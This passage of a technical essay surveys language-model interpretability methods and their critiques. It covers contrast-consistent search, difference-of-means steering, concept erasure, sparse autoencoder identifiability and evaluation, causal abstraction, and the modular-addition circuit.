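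$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make it zero by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25.

Burns and colleagues argued that truth has to be consistent in this way and that few other features in a language model would be. Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", so they counted whichever choice gave the higher accuracy. When they put wrong answers into the prompts to mislead the models, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but CCS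 stayed above 82 percent.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a low loss doesn't show that a probe tracks truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe has zero loss if it outputs $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ for questions with the property and the reverse for all others. They also proved that, for any probe, replacing $p^+$ and $p^-$ with $1 - p^+$ and $1 - p^-$ on any chosen set of questions leaves the loss unchanged, once the loss is corrected for an unintended preference for low probabilities. Any probe can therefore be changed to give any set of answers without changing its corrected loss.

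Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems don't show training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could represent it. The theorems show only that a low loss is no reason to think a probe has found truth. If CCS works, something else must favour truth over the alternatives, such as truth being the most prominent difference left in the activations.

Their experiments tested what happens when something else is more prominent. They gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many of the probes detected the added word perfectly instead. In another test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes detected her opinion instead of the review's. In a subtler version,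 the prompt stated that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave wrong answers about companies, although they differed from the others only in their random starting values. Simpler methods mostly kept giving the right answers.

The comparison with principal component analysis (PCA) is more damaging to the original justification. PCA finds the direction in which the activations vary most and ignores consistency. PCA and CCS agreed much more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. Farquhar and colleagues also cite a calculation from Burns's own results, in which a PCA version was 97 to 98 percent as effective as CCS. The consistency loss therefore fails a replacement test, because almost all of the benefit remains without it. Most of the benefit seems to come from the contrast pairs.

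*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the assumption that CCS relies on instead, which is that knowledge is the second most prominent difference between the two texts. The most prominent is the "Yes" or "No" at the end, which is removed by subtracting the averages. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that adding more consistency conditions to the loss would be enough. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what many different groups believe, and each group's beliefs can be consistent too. Burns had suggested there would be few enough of these truth-like features to check one by one.

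### The difference between two averages

When statements are labeled true or false, a simpler way to find a direction is to take the difference between the average activations for the true statements and for the false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared this difference of means with logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe.

Difference of means and logistic regression can disagree even on very simple data. Suppose the activations for two true statements are $(6, 5)$ and $(-4, -5)$, and those for two false ones are $(4, 5)$ and $(-6, -5)$. The averages are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, so the difference of means is $(2, 0)$. Logistic regression finds the direction $(1, -1)$, which gives both true statements a score of 1 and both false ones a score of $-1$. The difference of means gives one true statement a negative score and one false statement a positive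 score, so it classifies only half of them correctly. But it shows how the activations change when a statement goes from false to true. The logistic regression direction differs from this because it also cancels another feature that varies along $(1, 1)$.

Marks and Tegmark tested both directions by editing the activations of LLaMA-2 models. They found the directions from one set of statements, such as claims about which country a city is in, and added or subtracted them while the model judged whether Spanish translations were correct. An effect of 0 means the edit did nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements as true as confidently as it did true ones, or the reverse.

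| Statements used to find the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
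| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

With four sets of true and false statements, the difference of means had the largest effect in 14 of 16 comparisons. The methods classified the Spanish translations about equally well, so a direction's accuracy at classifying a concept is a poor guide to how well it can be used to edit that concept.

The last row of the table makes the results harder to interpret. Its directions came from text that was neither true nor false but ended in a likely or unlikely word, yet they still made the models treat many false translations as true. Among the translations, truth and probability were almost perfectly correlated, so an edit could change the model's answer by changing either. Marks and Tegmark say they can't explain why these directions worked so well. They also tested only simple statements, for which truth can't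 be separated from common belief.

### What the later proof shows

Nora Belrose explained the editing result afterwards in a post for EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The proof supposes that the model uses some concept we can't observe, which may differ from the one in our labels, for example because people labelled some misconceptions as true. The best linear predictor of the model's concept is $\eta(x) = \beta \cdot x + \alpha$, where $\beta$ is unknown. The only assumption about $\eta$ is that it predicts our labels better than a constant guess does, under a loss that is convex and falls as the predictor moves towards the right label. Most standard classification losses meet both conditions.

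Let $\delta$ be the difference of means. The assumption implies that $\beta \cdot \delta > 0$. Otherwise, $\eta$ would score true examples no higher on average than false ones. Because the loss is convex, replacing each score with its class average can't increase the loss, and then replacing both averages with the overall average can't either. But the result is a constant guess, which contradicts the assumption that $\eta$ does better than a constant guess.

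If someone edits $x$ by adding a step of fixed length in direction $u$, $\eta$ changes in proportion to $\beta \cdot u$. If they knew $\beta$, the best direction would be that of $\beta$. Since they don't, Belrose chooses the $u$ whose worst result over all allowed $\beta$ is as good as possible, and proves that it is the direction of $\delta$. Any other direction has a part perpendicular to $\delta$, and for some allowed $\beta$ that part lowers $\eta$. In the four-statement example, $\beta = (1, 2)$ is allowed if we scale it down enough. Adding $(1, -1)$, the logistic regression direction, then lowers $\eta$, while adding $(2, 0)$ raises it.

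The theorem therefore guarantees that the edit moves $\eta$ in the right direction, but not by any minimum amount. Scaling down any allowed $\beta$ keeps it allowed, so the guaranteed change can be arbitrarily small. The theorem also doesn't show that the difference of means is best in a typical case. Logistic regression sometimes did slightly better in the 70-billion-parameter model, which is consistent with the theorem because that model needn't be the worst case.

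The theorem also doesn't directly predict how a model will behave. $\eta$ is a linear function of the activations at one layer, but many nonlinear layers separate those activations from the output. The proof doesn't cover side effects either, and a large edit could push the activations outside their normal range and damage the model's other abilities. Because the proof allows for the wrong labels, it can't show which concept the edit changed. The directions found from likely and unlikely text may well satisfy the proof's assumption. The proof is a good reason to try the difference of means first, but anyone steering a model still has to measure the effects.

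Belrose's group had already proved, in related work on removing concepts, that a linear predictor can beat a constant guess at a two-valued concept if and only if the two class averages differ. A companion post from EleutherAI shows how to make the averages equal with the smallest change to the activations when the labels are available. If the two classes are equally common, each activation moves half of $\delta$ towards the other class. In the example, this moves both the true and the false statements to $(5, 5)$ and $(-5, -5)$, so the two classes become identical.

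Giving two classes equal averages usually doesn't make their distributions identical, so some information about the class remains. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank the classes. Suppose four true statements score 1, 1, 1 and $-3$, and every false statement scores 0. Both averages are zero, but a true statement outranks a false one 75 percent of the time. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that a common way of steering a concept out of a model is equivalent to LEACE, EleutherAI's erasure method, if the activations have zero mean and are uncorrelated with equal variances. The proof doesn't cover activations that fail these conditions.

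### When sparse autoencoders can find the right features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to find all of a model's concepts at once, without labels. They are based on the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions by using overlapping directions. This can work if few concepts are present at a time. For example, three unit vectors in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, can represent three concepts. If only one concept is present, the activation's dot product is 1 with that concept's vector and $-0.5$ with each of the others, and the function $\max(0, z)$ turns the negative values into 0. If all three are present equally, the vectors sum to zero.

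In general, the hypothesis is that $x = \sum_j a_j f_j$, where the $f_j$ are the concepts' directions and most of the strengths $a_j$ are zero. An SAE learns its own directions $d_j$, and an encoder that computes a strength $z_j$ for each, by minimising

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_j z_j d_j \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|.$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few directions. Researchers call each $z_j$ a latent. Variants limit the number of active latents in other ways. TopK, for example, keeps only the $k$ largest.

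The objective doesn't guarantee that the $d_j$ match the $f_j$. Suppose two concepts with perpendicular directions always occur together, each with strength 1. Two separate latents incur a penalty of $2\lambda$, but a single latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the activation just as well with a penalty of only about $1.41\lambda$. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) notes similar warnings from older theory about this kind of problem: the best solution is computationally hard to find in general, and under weak conditions the data don't determine a unique one.

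Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs could recover known features from artificial activations with 100 dimensions and 3,200 features, about 20 of which were active at a time. Every SAE had the right number of latents and the right target for how many should be active. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. Three other variants explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none, and one found only 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43 percent and the others 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones. All four explained 71 percent of the variance, so a good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

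Recovery is much easier when features are less crowded. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. An SAE recovered them almost perfectly if it had enough latents and a well-chosen $\lambda$. Nobody knows how crowded the activations of a real language model are.

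Each variant also makes a different assumption about how concepts are arranged. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives each assumption from the regions of activation space where a latent can be active.

| Variant | Where a latent is active | What this assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
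| TopK | In a set of pyramid-shaped regions | Angles separate the concepts, and each needs the same number of dimensions |

Suppose small, medium and large objects lie at 1, 2 and 3 along the same direction. No single flat boundary separates the medium ones from both of the others, so a ReLU latent can't isolate them. TopK's fixed $k$ can't adapt to concepts that need different numbers of dimensions. For example, some models seem to represent truth along one direction but the days of the week as a circle, which needs two dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues designed a variant called SpaDE to handle both problems, and report that it finds concepts that ReLU and TopK miss. This supports the theory, although some of the test data were built to have these properties.

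The choice of variant therefore partly determines which concepts people find, much as the choice of axioms determined which attribution method was "unique". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes an alternative that treats concepts as points instead of directions and reconstructs each activation as a weighted average of a few of those points.

### Random networks and random directions

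Without known correct answers to check against, researchers usually judge SAEs by whether people or language models can describe their latents. Heap and colleagues tested whether scores based on such descriptions depend on what a network has learned, using the kind of randomization test that guided backpropagation had failed. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described each latent, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in new texts were the ones that activated the latent.

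The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but random networks scored lower in smaller models. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. The superposition equation suggests why random networks score so well. If $x = \sum_j a_j f_j$, then multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives $Wx = \sum_j a_j\,(W f_j)$, which is just as sparse. Any sparse structure in the words themselves can therefore pass through a random layer, where an SAE can find it even though the network has learned nothing.

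Latents in random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, such as "trainers" or "tasks", whereas those in trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as latents for more abstract concepts should. Heap and colleagues conclude that the scores are insufficient, not that SAEs find nothing. They cite a chess study in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones.

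Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the language model. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with partly random versions. One version kept its directions $d_j$ fixed at random values, and another did the same with the encoder's weights. A "soft-frozen" version let each direction move as long as its cosine with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above.

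| Version | Variance explained (JumpReLU) | Score for targeted edits (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Random encoder weights | 0.60 | 0.63 |

An edit succeeds if, for example, it makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it associates with the city. The soft-frozen version nearly equalled or beat the fully trained one on this test and on descriptions, where it scored about 0.88 against 0.90. On a test of whether a single latent can identify a concept, completely random directions scored 0.70, the same as trained ones.

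The soft-frozen version isn't fully random, though. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, so more than a third of its squared length can come from training. With completely random directions, reconstruction and editing were clearly worse. These two tests can therefore detect some of what an SAE learns, while the single-latent test apparently can't. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

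### Comparing SAEs with simple probes

If SAEs find the concepts a model uses, their latents should help with practical tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 classification datasets, such as one on whether a headline appeared on the front page. They trained some probes on SAE latents from Gemma-2-9B and others directly on the model's activations. For each dataset, they used validation data to choose the best method, first excluding SAE probes and then including them. Including them slightly lowered average test performance. They also tried small datasets, unbalanced classes and wrong labels, where a good set of concepts should help most, but found no overall improvement.

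A latent can be very narrow. One for the phrase "living room" ranked English sentences almost perfectly, scoring 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. It scored only 0.64 on sentences translated into French because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

SAE probes beat the other methods on only 2.2 percent of the datasets. That share rose to 19.6 percent when the SAE probes could use every word in the text and the competing probes only the last one, but fell to 8.7 percent once Kantamneni and colleagues gave both sides both options. An SAE latent also revealed many wrong labels in a standard grammar dataset, but ordinary logistic regression found the same errors.

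These results are evidence against using SAEs to improve probes, but weaker evidence against the claim that SAE latents correspond to real concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a model's true concepts might give a probe only a small advantage. An SAE can also suggest concepts that nobody thought to label, which a probe trained on labels can't do.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

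Causal abstraction is a stricter test of an explanation because the explanation must predict the results of interventions. A researcher proposes an algorithm and a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They then replace the activations for one variable with those from another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every network matches every algorithm if the map can be any function, which makes this test uninformative. They also found a perfect match between language models with random weights and an algorithm for a grammatical task, even though those models couldn't do the task. A flexible enough map can do the computation itself. For example, if a network only stores two numbers, a map that adds them can make it look as if the network had computed their sum.

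Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only linear maps, which again assumes that concepts are directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that assumption, so the assumption needs separate evidence. Sutter's theorem about causal abstraction and Farquhar's about CCS both show that a criterion that sounded demanding excludes almost nothing without further assumptions.

### Mathematics after the fact

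Interpretability has had clearer successes with small networks. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around as hours do on a clock. The network represents each number by the sines and cosines of a few angles and combines them so that each possible answer $c$ to $a + b$ gets a score of roughly

$$\sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a + b - c)\right).$$

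The correct answer makes every cosine equal to 1. With $k = 1$ alone, an answer off by one would score 0.998, almost as high. With $k = 40$ it would score $-0.61$, so using several values of $k$ separates the right answer from the wrong ones.

It was easy to explain afterwards why this solution is natural. Adding a fixed number rotates every angle by the same amount, and the standard formulas for sines and cosines turn a sum of angles into products. Some mathematicians worry that this is typical of their role in interpretability, where they add rigour after the fact or build narrow models of effects that others have already observed. A theory that predicted the next algorithm would be more impressive. That may be possible, since Nanda says another researcher had roughly predicted this one.

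Defenders of the field usually reply that this is normal in a young science, much as LeCun did to the charge of alchemy. Physicists noticed that very different materials behave alike near certain transitions before theorists explained why, and that explanation led to some of the most useful mathematics in physics. Finding the framework in which a result looks natural can be hard, and it may be a necessary step towards predictions. They also object to judging the field by whether its tools beat simple baselines, arguing that this standard would have denied Darwin credit until someone used his ideas to breed better crops.

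This is a good argument for doing the mathematics, but it doesn't make today's tools more trustworthy. Nanda's explanation is convincing mainly because the network was small and its task had a known structure, so researchers could check the proposed algorithm against the weights. For a model like Gemma, nobody has a list of the true concepts to compare with an SAE's latents.
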